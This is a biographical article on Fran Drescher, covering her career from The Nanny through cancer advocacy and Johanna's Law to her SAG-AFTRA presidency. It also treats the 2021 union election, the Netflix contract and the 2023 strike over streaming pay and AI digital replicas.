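# Fran Drescher: from The Nanny to the presidency of SAG-AFTRA, 2021–2025

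## Acting, producing and cancer advocacy before the union, 1977–2020

Fran Drescher (born 1957) is an American actress, writer and producer from Queens, New York. She co-created and starred in *The Nanny*, a sitcom that CBS broadcast from 1993 to 1999, and after surviving uterine cancer she campaigned for earlier diagnosis of women's cancers. Members of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA elected her president in September 2021. She served from 15 October 2021 to 12 September 2025 and led the union through the 2023 actors' strike. Her opponents in the 2021 election criticized her limited union experience. The Nation's *How Fran Drescher Went From TV Nanny to Union Boss* quotes her reply that her life had prepared her for the job. She had worked mostly in television comedy and, after 2000, in health campaigning.

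SAG-AFTRA represents about 160,000 actors, broadcasters, recording artists and other performers. The Screen Actors Guild and the American Federation of Television and Radio Artists merged to form it in 2012. Its main agreement, the TV/Theatrical contract, covers film, scripted television and streaming. The union negotiates it with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios and streaming services. Much of their disagreement is over residuals, which performers receive on top of their fee for the shoot when a studio sells finished work for reruns, to a cable channel, on disc or to a streaming service. The studios calculate the amounts and the union administers them. The Nation traces the present system to a bargain that followed two simultaneous strikes, in which established writers and actors gave up residuals on nearly all films made before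 1960 in exchange for a pension plan, a health plan and residuals on later films shown on television. Some older actors' pay cheques can consist entirely of residuals, and streaming services pay less, and less often, than broadcasters did.

Drescher started with a very small part in *Saturday Night Fever* (1977) as Connie, who asks John Travolta's character whether he is as good in bed as he is on the dance floor. Her supporting roles through the 1980s were nearly all comic, though she also appeared in Miloš Forman's period drama *Ragtime* (1981). In *This Is Spinal Tap* (1984), a mock documentary about a rock band, she played the publicist Bobbi Flekman, whom she played again in an episode of *The Nanny*. By 1991 she was co-starring in the CBS sitcom *Princesses*, which lasted eight episodes.

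Drescher did not much like where her career was heading. After her union presidency, she told Letonja (*In Conversation with Fran Drescher*) that she had been finished with playing "the nutty neighbor, the third banana". She said she "needed to be in charge" and had given herself a couple of years to become a writer and producer or leave the business.

### The Nanny

On a transatlantic flight in 1991, Drescher met Jeff Sagansky, the president of CBS, and persuaded him to hear a sitcom pitch from her and Peter Marc Jacobson, her longtime writing partner and then-husband. They did not yet have an idea for a show. Drescher thought of one in London, where she was visiting the model and actress Twiggy Lawson and went shopping with Lawson's teenage daughter. She noticed that she was talking to the girl less like a parent than like a funny friend with self-serving advice. She phoned Jacobson and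 proposed a version of *The Sound of Music* in which she, instead of Julie Andrews, arrives at the door.

Sagansky brought in Robert Sternin and Prudence Fraser, a married couple and experienced producers who had worked with Drescher on *Who's the Boss?*. The four wrote the pilot together, so the credits list Drescher and Jacobson as the series' creators and Sternin and Fraser as its developers. In the story, Fran Fine, from Flushing, Queens, loses both her boyfriend and her job at the bridal shop he owns. She turns up at the Manhattan house of Maxwell Sheffield, a widowed Broadway producer, to sell cosmetics, and he hires her to look after his three children. Drescher took the names of Fran's parents and grandmother from her own family. The bridal shop was a tribute to her mother, who had worked in one.

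Sponsors thought Drescher's character, Fran, was too obviously Jewish, and The Nation reports that they and the network wanted her to be Italian. Drescher refused because television leaves an actor little time and a Jewish woman from Queens was the person she could play most truthfully. To address the sponsors' worry, the producers made the Sheffields British, so that the audience would side with Fran as the American in the house. Drescher told Letonja that no Jewish actor had played an openly Jewish lead in prime time since Molly Goldberg in the 1940s. That is her own reckoning, but the sponsors' worry suggests that such a character was at least unusual.

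The show came close to cancellation in its first year, when it finished 65th in the season's ratings. Sagansky kept it on the air, citing how well the pilot had tested. It rose to 25th and then 16th, fell again, and ended in June 1999 after 146 episodes. By then Drescher had most of the control she had wanted. She was an executive producer by the fourth season, she and Sternin worked out the story outlines, and she shared writing credits with Jacobson on several scripts. She had also wanted to be showrunner, the person in overall charge of the writing and production, but Jacobson held that title. Drescher also changed how the show recorded laughter. Armed men had broken into her home and attacked her in 1985, and she did not want strangers in the studio. The production hired a casting agency to supply screened "laughers" and added their recorded laughter to the soundtrack afterwards.

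Most of the comedy in *The Nanny* comes from class. The Nation calls the show "Upstairs, Downstairs on laughing gas", after the British drama about masters and servants, and singles out "The Strike", an episode about class division. CBS broadcast it on 28 November 1994, as the thirteenth episode of the second season, to 19.4 million viewers. When Maxwell and Fran run into a picket line on the opening night of his new play, he crosses it but she stops, explaining that her aunt would turn in her grave, which the aunt's union had paid for. France (2023), in *Fran Drescher's journey from 'The Nanny' to Hollywood union boss*, recalls that Fran also cites her mother's three rules against touching public toilets, crossing picket lines and wearing musk oil to the zoo.

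Both those accounts date from the year of the actors' strike, and both end with Fran's refusal to cross the picket line. In the episode, Maxwell then forces her across it, and the incident brings the pair some unwelcome press. Janis Hirsch, a writer on the show, wrote the script, so it is weak evidence of what Drescher herself thought about labour in 1994. Drescher has since embraced the episode, telling The Nation that Maxwell was management, while Fran "was raised to always support labor".

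*The Nanny* received twelve Emmy nominations and won once, for costumes. Drescher was nominated twice for an Emmy and twice for a Golden Globe, each time for best comedy actress, but won neither award. The show's many years of reruns are a fair example of why actors care about residuals. Local stations began rerunning it in September 1997, two years before the last new episode. The cable channel Lifetime carried it from 2000 to 2008, other channels followed, and producers in several countries made their own versions.

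Nothing she made afterwards ran nearly as long. She starred in *Living with Fran* (2005–2006) as a middle-aged mother whose boyfriend is half her age, and it lasted two seasons. In 2010 she hosted and executive-produced a daytime talk show that ended after a three-week trial. She and Jacobson created *Happily Divorced* (2011–2013) together, as they had *The Nanny*, drawing on their own marriage, which had ended in 1999, and his later coming out as gay. She was its star and an executive producer for 34 episodes. To promote it, she used a minister's licence to marry three gay couples in New York. She made her Broadway debut in February 2014, playing the stepmother in *Cinderella* for ten weeks. In 2020 she had a main role in *Indebted*, an NBC sitcom that ran for twelve episodes, and was writing the script for a stage musical of *The Nanny* with Jacobson.

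### Cancer Schmancer and Johanna's Law

Eight doctors misread Drescher's symptoms over two years before she learned that she had uterine cancer. On 21 June 2000, surgeons at Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles performed a radical hysterectomy, and she needed no further treatment. Her book about the experience, *Cancer Schmancer* (2002), urges readers to learn the early warning signs and to treat their doctors as partners rather than as parents.

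In June 2007, on the seventh anniversary of the operation, she launched a non-profit organisation with the same name. Its only aim at first was for doctors to find every woman's cancer at Stage 1, when it is easiest to cure. Its agenda has since widened considerably. Ford, in *Fran Drescher and leading scientists discuss environmental risks and women's cancers*, describes her speaking on that subject to a full room on Capitol Hill, where about a third of the audience were spouses of legislators and diplomats. She told Letonja that food, cosmetics, cleaning products and garden chemicals were "all contributing to disease". This is a far larger claim than the one about early detection, and she gave Letonja no evidence for it.

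Her best-known political achievement, the passage of Johanna's Law, came before the non-profit existed. When she became president, SAG-AFTRA published a biography calling her "responsible for unanimous passage of a bill in Congress". The bill was H.R. 1245 of the 109th Congress, formally the Gynecologic Cancer Education and Awareness Act. It was named after Johanna Silver Gordon, a Michigan schoolteacher who mistook her first symptoms for a stomach complaint. Her ovarian cancer had reached stage 3 by the time doctors diagnosed it, and she died in August 2000.

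Gordon's sister, Sheryl Silver, started the campaign. Representative Sander Levin, in whose Michigan district Gordon had taught, said in November 2006 that Silver had first come to him more than four years earlier. A first version of the bill followed in 2003. *Johanna's Law*, a notice posted on a cancer patients' forum by a member called groundeffect, names Levin and Representative Kay Granger as the bill's sponsors and asks readers to write to Congress in support. That version did not become law. On 10 March 2005, Representative Darrell Issa of California introduced the one that did, according to NIH's *H.R. 1245—The Gynecologic Cancer Education and Awareness Act of 2005*.

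*Senate Hearing 109-220*, from the same Congress, lists Drescher among the witnesses before an appropriations subcommittee, alongside Silver and the head of the National Cancer Institute. Senator Arlen Specter, who chaired the hearing, introduced her as a star who had drawn "very significant public attention" to the issue.

The law is short. Its text, U.S. Congress' *Gynecologic Cancer Education and Awareness Act of 2005* (2007), required the Secretary of Health and Human Services to run a national campaign to teach women and health workers about gynecologic cancers, chiefly those of the ovary, cervix and uterus. The campaign had two parts:

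- a stock of written information, free for anyone to request;
- public service announcements that described early warning signs and risk factors and encouraged women to ask their doctors about them.

The secretary also had to report to Congress within six months on what the department had already done about cancer awareness, and to produce a strategy for improving that work within another three months. Supporters had at first asked for $45 million. Congress authorised up to $16.5 million for the fiscal years 2007 to 2009, but still had to vote the money separately.

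Profiles differ on the dates of these events. The Nation puts the signing in 2005, which is only the year in the bill's title. The legislative record gives the following sequence.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 March 2005 | Issa introduces H.R. 1245 in the House |
| 14 November 2006 | The House passes it |
| 8 December 2006 | The Senate passes an amended version |
| 9 December 2006 | The House accepts the Senate's amendment |
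| 12 January 2007 | President George W. Bush signs it |

The only uncertainty is the date of the House's final agreement, which the printed law lists as 8 December and the Women's Congressional Policy Institute's *Congress Approves Gynecologic Cancer Bill* (2006) gives as 9 December.

The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent, which means that a senator asked for it to pass and nobody objected. The Senate handles a great deal of uncontroversial business this way. Drescher told Letonja that unanimous consent "means all 100 senators said 'Yes Fran'", but there was no roll call. The House had passed the bill in November under a fast procedure that needs two-thirds of those voting, and it recorded no individual votes either. Support was still broad, with 257 House members, more than half the chamber, and 42 senators as co-sponsors.

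The members who spoke in the House debate credited other people for the bill and did not mention Drescher (Congressional Record, 2006). Representative Dan Burton called Silver "the architect of this bill" and thanked Kolleen Stacy, a constituent with ovarian cancer who had brought it to his attention. Issa said that he had taken up the cause after his legislative director fell ill with cervical cancer. Representative Rosa DeLauro, who had survived ovarian cancer twenty years before, praised Silver's "passion and her tenacity", and Levin singled out a member of his staff who had worked on the text for three years. Sandy Rollman Ovarian Cancer Foundation's *Johanna's Law Passed in the House of Representatives* (2006) likewise presents the vote as the result of three years' work by Silver and ovarian cancer advocates.

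In the Congressional Record's *Gynecologic Cancer Education and Awareness Act of 2005* (2006), Senator Tom Coburn of Oklahoma, a doctor, thanks Specter, Issa, "cancer survivor Fran Drescher" and the "countless other activists" who had championed the bill. Coburn had written a law in 2000 that ordered federal agencies to educate the public about cervical cancer and the virus that causes it, and he complained that they had ignored it for six years. At his urging, Specter agreed to add a deadline of 1 March 2008, after which the department would have to explain the delay to Congress every three months until it complied. Because of the 2000 law, Drescher's description of the 2005 act as the first gynecologic cancer awareness act in American history is accurate only in the sense that it was the first to cover these cancers as a group.

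The union's biography overstates Drescher's role in the law. She brought fame and a first-hand story to a bill that Silver had conceived and that members of both parties had been promoting since 2003. She testified and lobbied for it, and a senator who had no need to flatter her named her as one of the handful of people who got it passed. France wrote that she helped secure the law's passage, which seems about right.

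The law had a modest but lasting effect. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used it to set up the Inside Knowledge campaign, which Ovarian Cancer Research Alliance's *Everything You Need to Know About Johanna's Law and Reauthorization* describes as an effort to correct common mistakes about these cancers and how doctors screen for them. By April 2013 the public had used more than 1.4 million items from the campaign's website, though this figure measures its reach, not whether cancers were diagnosed earlier. Congress renewed the authorisation at $18 million for 2012 to 2014. Advocates still have to press for the money every year, and Ovarian Cancer Research Alliance's *Action Alert 2027 Gynecologic Cancer Funding* asks supporters to seek $15 million for fiscal 2027.

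The law helped Drescher gain a government role. In September 2008 the State Department appointed her Public Diplomacy Envoy for Women's Health Issues, although she was a Democrat and the administration was Republican. She travelled abroad to meet health organisations and women's groups and to talk about cancer detection and patients' rights. Her first trip, that same month, was to Serbia, Hungary, Romania and Poland. According to SAG-AFTRA, she kept the role under President Obama.

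### Politics before 2021

Serving as an envoy made Drescher want a larger political role. She had backed Hillary Clinton for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2008, and when Clinton left the Senate to become secretary of state, Drescher made it known that she wanted to serve out the term. "My political ambitions have been long developing," she later told The Nation. She did not pursue the seat. In 2012 she endorsed Obama for re-election.

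Drescher's politics resembled those of many Hollywood Democrats until around 2016, when they became harder to place. In 2015 she had spoken well of Clinton. The next year she called Bernie Sanders, Clinton's left-wing rival, a "shill" for Clinton, and then supported neither. In 2017 she posted a series of emoji-filled messages on social media against "big biz greed" and the ruling class. After bloggers noticed, she went further in an interview, saying that she was against capitalism, speaking warmly of the Green Party and implying that Sanders had sold out by running as a Democrat. *The Cut*, a website of *New York* magazine, called her an "anti-capitalist icon". She drew similar enthusiasm in 2020 when she tweeted in support of a general strike.

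The Nation, itself a left-wing magazine, considers the label overstated and describes her as more of a left-libertarian, with some conventional liberalism, New Age spirituality and "old-school working-class values". It cites her support for gun ownership and Israel, and her mistrust of both vaccines and Monsanto, the agricultural chemicals company. It traces her suspicion of authority to the years of misdiagnosis, and says her belief that greed lies behind all the world's troubles came from a former partner, the technology entrepreneur and anti-vaccine campaigner Shiva Ayyadurai.

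Some of that evidence is irrelevant, since a person can own a gun and oppose capitalism. Her public work is stronger evidence. She had lobbied Congress for a health education bill that had few opponents in either party, represented the State Department abroad and shown an interest in a Senate seat. Even when she complained about industry, she proposed a market remedy, telling Letonja that she wants Cancer Schmancer's followers to use "their purchasing power" to push manufacturers towards safer products. Her anger at large companies was real, and she had voiced it for years before she bargained with any studio, but up to 2020 she had asked people to shop differently far more often than to organise.

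## The 2021 election against Matthew Modine and the first two years

The factions that contested the 2021 election were older than SAG-AFTRA. Membership First led the Screen Actors Guild (SAG) in the early 2000s and believed in holding out for better contracts. The group that became Unite for Strength thought the guild's main weakness was competition from AFTRA, the other performers' union. Digital technology had made it less clear which union covered which television work, so a studio could work with whichever asked for less. An attempt to merge the unions failed in the early 2000s.

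The 2008 negotiations turned this disagreement into a lasting grudge. The two unions had agreed to negotiate jointly but fell out. AFTRA settled, while SAG, under Membership First, held out for more. SAG's members worked for months without a contract, and most new television deals went to AFTRA. SAG's board then split over whether to hold a strike vote. SHOOT reported that at one two-day meeting, board members tried and failed to fire the guild's lead negotiator, who wanted the vote. Membership First also led an eight-hour discussion of whether to end the first day at 10 p.m. or 1 a.m.

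Unite for Strength won control of the guild and completed its merger with AFTRA in 2012. Jonathan Handel, an entertainment lawyer who has advised SAG-AFTRA, told The Nation that militancy "only takes you so far if you don't have a Plan B". Membership First's supporters thought that AFTRA had given in to the studios and that Unite for Strength had embraced it anyway. By 2021, Membership First was the smaller faction nationally but ran the union's Los Angeles local.

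### The health plan

On 12 August 2020, when the pandemic had shut down most productions, the trustees of the SAG-AFTRA Health Plan announced that it would cover fewer people. Until then, members could qualify for a basic plan by earning about $18,000 a year or for a better one by earning $35,020, according to News Sniffer's *SAG-AFTRA Members Complain of Changes in Health Insurance* (2020), a stored copy of a New York Times report. The trustees replaced both with a single plan that required earnings of $25,950. They also stopped counting residuals towards that figure for members over 65 who were drawing their pensions.

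SOS Health Plan, a website Membership First used to campaign against the changes, counted 11,750 people who would lose their coverage, including 8,200 older performers. That was 36% of everyone in the plan. Actors in commercials had particular reason to worry, because most of their income comes from residuals. Membership First's *Health Plan* calculates that one over 65, working at the union minimum, would need to film 37 days a year to qualify. Sharon Stone announced that she had lost her coverage because she fell $13 short. Former SAG president Ed Asner and nine other members sued the trustees for age discrimination.

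The union's leaders accused their critics of misleading members. SAG-AFTRA said in a letter that without large changes the plan's reserves would have run out by 2024. Older performers would keep Medicare, the federal insurance for people over 65, and would receive a stipend towards supplementary cover. Some of the others could stay on the union plan for 12 to 18 months at a fifth of the premium usually charged to people who lose eligibility. Unite for Strength added that the decision belonged to the plan's 38 trustees, 18 of whom the studios choose, not to the union's president.

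Membership First answered that the union's national board appoints trustees and that the plan is funded by money the union negotiates. Its more damaging charge was that some trustees had known of the shortfall for two years and told nobody, even though they also sat on the committees that bargained with advertisers, Netflix and the studios in 2019 and 2020. As a result, it said, the negotiators did not know to ask for more. The leadership did not settle this in its letter, but it called the cost of healthcare "the root of the problem" and said the shutdown had made it worse. The plan was therefore in trouble before the pandemic, and the members who had just voted on a new studio contract had good reason to ask why they were told only after the vote.

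### Recruiting Drescher

Gabrielle Carteris, who had been president since 2016, announced in the summer of 2021 that she would not seek a third term. The Nation presents her departure as part of the fallout from the health plan, while Carteris spoke of passing the baton "with joy and humility". Her position was weaker than her two election wins suggest. In 2019 she had beaten Modine by 13,537 votes to 10,683, but a third candidate took 5,048, so more members had voted against her than for her (TheWrap, *SAG-AFTRA President Candidates Fran Drescher, Matthew Modine Set Platforms*).

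Carteris and Unite for Strength backed Drescher, who said she was "honored to have been asked to run". Membership First's supporters complained that Unite for Strength had picked her for her name rather than her negotiating skill. Drescher's own account mostly supports the claim about her name. She told Hinchliffe (2022), in *Fran Drescher is wielding her ‘star power’ to maximize SAG-AFTRA’s influence*, that asking her was a "strategic move" by Carteris, who hoped a celebrity would make the union more prominent. The union's leaders also wanted someone who could lobby in Washington, which she had done for years.

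### The campaign

Drescher had never held a union office, so she campaigned on the rest of her career. In SAG-AFTRA's *Voter's Guide and Voting Instructions for the 2021 National Officers Election* (2021), she wrote that her many jobs on *The Nanny* had prepared her to deal with studios and networks. She also cited Cancer Schmancer, her State Department role and Johanna's Law, which she described as a bill that "I passed". All three had grown out of her illness. She overstated some of this record, taking sole credit for the law and writing as if she were still an envoy.

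Drescher planned to cut the union's overheads by moving more of its work online, spend the savings on members and redefine the terms for streaming. Above all, she promised to reunite a "dysfunctional and divided" union and challenge the status quo, even though her own faction had been in charge for 12 years.

Modine, an actor best known for *Full Metal Jacket* (1987), had spent four years on the union's national and local boards. He said the leadership had negotiated weak contracts and pushed older members off a plan they had paid into throughout their careers. He and his running mate, Joely Fisher, wanted new trustees and higher contributions from the studios. A studio pays into the plan only on the first $15,000 of an actor's fee for a half-hour episode, or $24,500 for an hour-long one. Membership First said that these caps had not moved since 1982 and that inflation alone would have raised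 them to $41,000 and $67,000. This was the campaign's most specific proposal, but Modine could not have carried it out without the studios' consent, and the leadership maintained that higher contributions alone would not have saved the plan.

The two sides agreed on most other matters. Backstage's *The SAG-AFTRA Presidential Election, Explained* lists better pay, residuals and health coverage, and stronger protection from sexual harassment, as goals of both. Tom Hanks and Rosario Dawson supported Drescher, while Whoopi Goldberg and Liam Neeson supported Modine. Charles Shaughnessy, who played Maxwell Sheffield opposite Drescher in *The Nanny*, also endorsed Modine.

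The campaign was much nastier than these differences would explain. Unite for Strength accused its rivals of "harboring" board members with links to the NXIVM cult and others who had threatened to shoot supporters of vaccine requirements. A Membership First spokesperson dismissed the accusation with an obscenity and challenged Unite for Strength to name the people it meant.

A formal complaint was also filed over an on-air interview with Fisher on 4 August. The interviewer, Sam Rubin, was a journalist at the Los Angeles television station KTLA and a candidate on the Membership First slate. The union's election committee found that the interview broke a federal law against using an employer's resources to promote a candidate, and said KTLA should offer Unite for Strength equal time. According to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA elects Fran Drescher as president* (2021), Fisher called the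 claim spurious and pointed to Drescher's own high-profile interviews. Modine's lawyer called the finding "a political bludgeon".

### A split result

The union counted the votes on 2 September 2021. Members had returned 32,362 of the 122,154 ballots it mailed, or 26.49%. SAG-AFTRA's *Official Tabulation Results* (2021) gives these totals:

| Office | Candidate | Faction | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
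| President | Fran Drescher | Unite for Strength | 16,958 | 52.45% |
| President | Matthew Modine | Membership First | 15,371 | 47.55% |
| Secretary-treasurer | Joely Fisher | Membership First | 18,547 | 57.71% |
| Secretary-treasurer | Anthony Rapp | Unite for Strength | 13,593 | 42.29% |

Drescher won by 1,587 votes, with the support of about one in seven of the members who received a ballot. Members vote for the two offices separately, so they could choose a president from one faction and a secretary-treasurer, who oversees the union's finances, from the other. More than 3,100 members must have voted for both Drescher and Fisher. Fisher, who had campaigned against the "Health Care disaster", easily beat Drescher's running mate, Rapp. Drescher most likely won in spite of her faction's record, helped by her fame and her lack of a past in the union. Backstage's *Fran Drescher Elected President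 of SAG-AFTRA* reports that this was the third split ticket since the merger.

Sources disagree about when her term began. SAG-AFTRA announced on the day of the count that both officers' terms had started as soon as it certified the result, while Backstage dates the certification to 3 September. Some sources give 15 October, the opening day of the union's convention, where delegates elected the vice-presidents. Drescher closed the convention by promising to lead "without bias or partisanship".

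Shaan Sharma, a self-described independent who ran on the Membership First slate, told The Nation that the elections after Drescher's brought in many Unite for Strength figures with too much baggage. He thought she was too new to realise how this would look to the other side.

### An unpaid president and a professional negotiator

The presidency of SAG-AFTRA is a volunteer post, though Drescher told Hinchliffe that it could take up to seven hours of her day. The president heads the national board, speaks for the members in public and oversees policy and bargaining. The salaried national executive director runs the staff and is the chief negotiator. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland took that job shortly before Drescher announced her candidacy, replacing David White, who stepped down after 12 years. Because Crabtree-Ireland was the chief negotiator, Drescher did not need to be an expert in contract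 law, which weakens the complaint about her inexperience. But she depended heavily on people who had served the previous leadership.

A board meeting in April 2022 gives a fair picture of how they divided the work. Drescher joined by video from Washington, where she was lobbying and attending the White House Correspondents' Dinner. Crabtree-Ireland reported on employment, contract talks and a planned health programme for retirees. SAG-AFTRA lists three bills that Drescher was promoting on that trip:

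- the American Music Fairness Act, to make AM and FM radio stations pay performers when they play their recordings;
- the Performing Artist Tax Parity Act, to give middle-income performers better tax deductions;
- the CROWN Act, against discrimination over natural hair at work and school.

She was good at drawing attention to such causes, but this did not bring quick results. In her letter to members in late 2022, published by SAG-AFTRA, she wrote that the tax bill had a chance of passing before the session ended. It did not pass, and its sponsors had to reintroduce it in 2023. In the same letter, she announced health plans for older members, available by 1 January, which she said she had promised when she took office. These plans supplemented Medicare but did not put anyone back on the plan that the trustees had cut.

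### Vaccine mandates

Drescher's most public disagreement was with her own union's policy on vaccine mandates. In June 2021, before she took office, the national board had voted, with 75% in favor, to let its staff approve mandates that met certain conditions, the Los Angeles Business Journal reported. The next month the Hollywood unions and the AMPTP agreed to let producers decide, for each production, whether to require vaccination in Zone A, the part of a set where actors work without masks. The law required productions to accommodate people with a disability or a sincere religious objection.

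Drescher was vaccinated but thought the vaccination rule was discriminatory. In August 2022 she wrote in the union's magazine that it came close to violating religious freedom, disability rights and "body sovereignty", and asked whether employers would demand a monkeypox vaccine next. She called a special meeting of the national board that September and brought in an epidemiologist, Harvey Risch. Robb (2022), reporting for Deadline, wrote that the board met for three hours and did not change the policy. SAG-AFTRA then joined the other unions in extending the safety agreement, including the option to mandate vaccination.

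Drescher got the union to survey its members on the issue, and in November she posted a video praising Disney for dropping its mandate. Fox News reported that in the video she called it "ludicrous" to think that everyone on the planet could take one vaccine. But the Hollywood rule did not require even everyone on a set to be vaccinated. A better argument, which TVNewsCheck attributes to opponents of the mandate in general, was that productions too rarely granted the exemptions. Drescher wrote that some unvaccinated members had lost their agents, their medical benefits and their livelihoods. Union supporters of the mandate replied that vaccination had saved the lives of many people in the industry, and Crabtree-Ireland credited the wider safety rules with bringing jobs back.

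The whole agreement expired on 11 May 2023, the day the federal government ended the public health emergency. Drescher had wanted this outcome, but the government's decision influenced the timing more than she did.

### The Netflix agreement

Bargaining gave Drescher a better chance to unite the factions. SAG-AFTRA had a separate contract with Netflix, first signed in 2019, and negotiated its replacement between 27 June and 2 August 2022. Drescher chaired a committee with members from both factions, and staff negotiator Ray Rodriguez led the talks under Crabtree-Ireland.

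The main gains were for series regulars, actors under contract for a whole season who often could not take other jobs while they waited for the next one. SAG-AFTRA's *Netflix Agreement Referendum Booklet* (2022) explains the new terms:

- **Other work.** A regular could accept any number of guest roles and one secondary role as a regular on another series each year. Netflix also had to leave at least three months after each season in which the actor could take such work without checking with it first.
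- **Waiting.** Netflix had to decide whether to bring an actor back within 18 months of the start of filming, instead of a year from the end of it. It could still buy extra time, but less of it and at a higher price.
- **Who was covered.** These protections had applied only to actors who made less than $40,000 an episode. The limit rose to $65,000 for half-hour shows and $70,000 for hour-long ones.

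The contract also extended union terms to Spanish-language dubbing and to some background actors around Albuquerque, and gave stunt coordinators their first residuals on Netflix shows. In return for the new rules on regulars, the union agreed either to withdraw a California bill on exclusivity it had been promoting or to ensure that Netflix was exempt. Members ratified the agreement on 31 August with 89.03% in favour.

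Drescher said that journeyman actors, "often squeezed in the middle", would benefit most. Sharma disagreed, telling The Nation that the deal "mainly served those at the top who are already working" and neglected the 85% of members who were still trying to make a living from acting. The terms partly support him. An actor who makes $60,000 an episode is not squeezed in the ordinary sense, and the freedom to take a second series doesn't help actors who can't get work on one. But the background actors and dubbers were not at the top, and a contract with one employer can do little for people that employer does not hire.

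The agreement left minimum pay and the structure of streaming residuals for the AMPTP talks in 2023. Netflix would now bargain as part of the AMPTP, and its no-strike clause would expire on 30 June 2023 along with the other studios' contracts. The union could therefore legally strike all of them at once.

### Former opponents

Sharma disliked the deal but praised how Drescher had reached it. He said the committee had worked together very well and that he could not remember a more harmonious contract presentation to the board. Sheryl Lee Ralph, who had won office in the Los Angeles local on the Membership First ticket because of the health plan, said that Drescher was "not going to be a puppet". Jodi Long, the local's president, had also backed Modine. She had been ready to quit after every national board meeting. But after the election she and Drescher walked their dogs on the beach, and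 Long came to think that they would both fight for members without worrying about appeasing the other side.

All three held positions in the union and dealt with Drescher in person. Zinnia Su, a former board member of the Seattle local who did not earn enough from acting to qualify for health insurance, had noticed little change. A vocal minority of members also remained strongly critical online. The truce held, at least among the officers. Fisher, who had promised in 2021 to hold Drescher to her word, ran for re-election with her two years later.

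## The 2023 strike, the re-election and the contract

Before its 2023 talks with the AMPTP, the union asked its members to authorize a strike. In early June, SAG-AFTRA (2023) announced that 97.91% of voters had approved, on a turnout of 47.69%. The vote allowed the national board to call a strike if the negotiations, which opened on 7 June, went badly. "We are in it to win it," Drescher told members.

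Shortly before the contract was due to expire on 30 June 2023, Drescher called the talks "extremely productive" in a video message and promised "a seminal deal", according to Entertainment Tonight's *Meryl Streep, Jennifer Lawrence and More SAG Actors Threaten to Strike*. Some actors feared that a smooth negotiation meant a weak contract. More than 1,000, including Meryl Streep, Jennifer Lawrence and Bob Odenkirk, signed a letter saying they were "ready to make sacrifices that leadership is not", Fortune (2023) reported. The union and the studios then extended the contract to 12 July. Talks had also run past the deadline in 2014 and 2017, and both times they ended in agreement.

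Drescher spent the last weekend before the new deadline at a Dolce & Gabbana fashion event in Italy. Kim Kardashian posted a photograph of the two of them, and TheWrap's *Fran Drescher Slammed for Italy Trip, Kim Kardashian Pic* quotes a complaint about "let them eat cake vibes". The A.V. Club's *Fran Drescher criticized for hanging out with Kim Kardashian in Italy* quotes a union spokesperson's reply that Drescher was there to work as a brand ambassador, that the negotiating committee had known about the commitment, and that she had joined the talks every day in person or by video. Drescher later said that she had met Kardashian only moments before the photograph, according to The Mary Sue's *Fran Drescher explains how her work in Italy was used to undermine*. If she did join every session, the trip did little harm to the negotiations, but it was badly timed for a president whom members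 already suspected of being too willing to settle.

### The speech of 13 July

The talks failed, and on 13 July Drescher announced the strike to the press. She had planned to read a short statement and take questions. She looked at the text, decided "I can't say this" and spoke without it, she said in an interview quoted in TheWrap's *Fran Drescher Says Rousing SAG Speech Was Unscripted*.

The speech lasted about five minutes. TVLine's *Watch SAG President Fran Drescher's Fiery, Instantly Iconic Speech* has the full text. Drescher accused the studios of pleading poverty while "giving hundreds of millions of dollars to their CEOs" and of standing on the wrong side of history, and said "shame on them". She gave no figures for what the union wanted or the studios had offered. Her only argument about the contract itself was that streaming and AI had changed the whole business, so the union could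 no longer accept small improvements to the old terms. She compared accepting them to moving the furniture on the Titanic.

She had made similar complaints about corporate greed since at least 2017, but this time some 65,000 actors were about to stop work. They joined more than 11,000 writers who had been on strike since May, and it was the first time since 1960 that actors and writers had struck together. Many members and observers saw 13 July as "the day she truly became president", according to the Butler Eagle's *Fran Drescher says actors strike she's leading is an 'inflection point'*.

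### Scans, consent and the AMPTP's offer

That week, Crabtree-Ireland accused the studios of wanting to scan background actors, pay them for one day, and then own the scan and use it "for the rest of eternity" in any project, without consent or further pay. The AMPTP had called its AI proposal "groundbreaking". Its spokesperson, Scott Rowe, denied the accusation and said a company could use a background actor's digital replica only in the film it had hired that actor for.

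Barry Diller, a former head of Paramount Pictures, thought both sides were too worried about AI. Mollman (2023), in *Barry Diller calls A.I. ‘overhyped to death’*, reports that he expected it to assist writers, not replace them, and thought it posed no danger to most performers. He was more afraid that a strike lasting until Christmas would leave streaming services with too few programmes and drive away subscribers. His forecast did not really answer the union, because even if AI replaced hardly anyone, actors and studios would still have to agree on who controlled scans of performers.

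By October the disagreement was narrower. In a statement that month, the AMPTP (2023) said it had offered to require:

- advance consent from performers and background actors to create and use a digital replica;
- written consent to a description of how the studio would use the replica in the film;
- fresh consent, and payment, for any later use;
- consent to any digital alteration that would change the nature of a performance.

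The union replied that the companies were still demanding this consent on an actor's first day of employment, and for "an entire cinematic universe", according to REVOLT's *SAG-AFTRA to strike after new negotiations break down* (2023). Both sides now accepted that a studio had to ask, but they disagreed about when. The timing mattered because an actor who refused on the first day might lose the job.

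### Re-election during the strike

The two sides held no talks for most of the summer. Drescher said in August that the AMPTP had not contacted the union about resuming them, and she wondered whether the "silent treatment" was a tactic to wear members down.

On 8 September 2023, with the strike still under way, Drescher won a second term with 23,080 votes to 5,276 for Maya Gilbert-Dunbar (SAG-AFTRA, 2023). Fisher, once the rival faction's candidate, kept her post as secretary-treasurer with 19,777 votes to Peter Antico's 8,361. Turnout was 22.84%, lower than in 2021, but Drescher received over 6,000 more votes than she had that year. Members had an obvious reason not to change leaders during a strike, but her margin of more than four to one also suggests that few still thought her too soft.

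### The fight over streaming pay

Drescher's argument about streaming came partly from her own career. Performers on *The Nanny* still receive residuals, but a streaming service uses a new show to attract subscribers and may never sell it to anyone else. In Next Avenue's *SAG-AFTRA President Fran Drescher Shows Her Strength*, she said the union therefore could not bargain with these services as it had with the networks.

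Drescher proposed that performers receive a share of streaming revenue. The studios refused, so the union proposed a fee for each subscriber instead, which it put at less than 57 cents a year. Talks had resumed on 2 October, days after the writers settled, but the AMPTP suspended them on 11 October. It said the union's proposal would cost more than $800 million a year, "an untenable economic burden". According to Dalton (2023), in *Hollywood strike grinds on as actors, studios flame each other over breakdown*, the union told members that this figure was 60% too high. That would make the real cost about $500 million.

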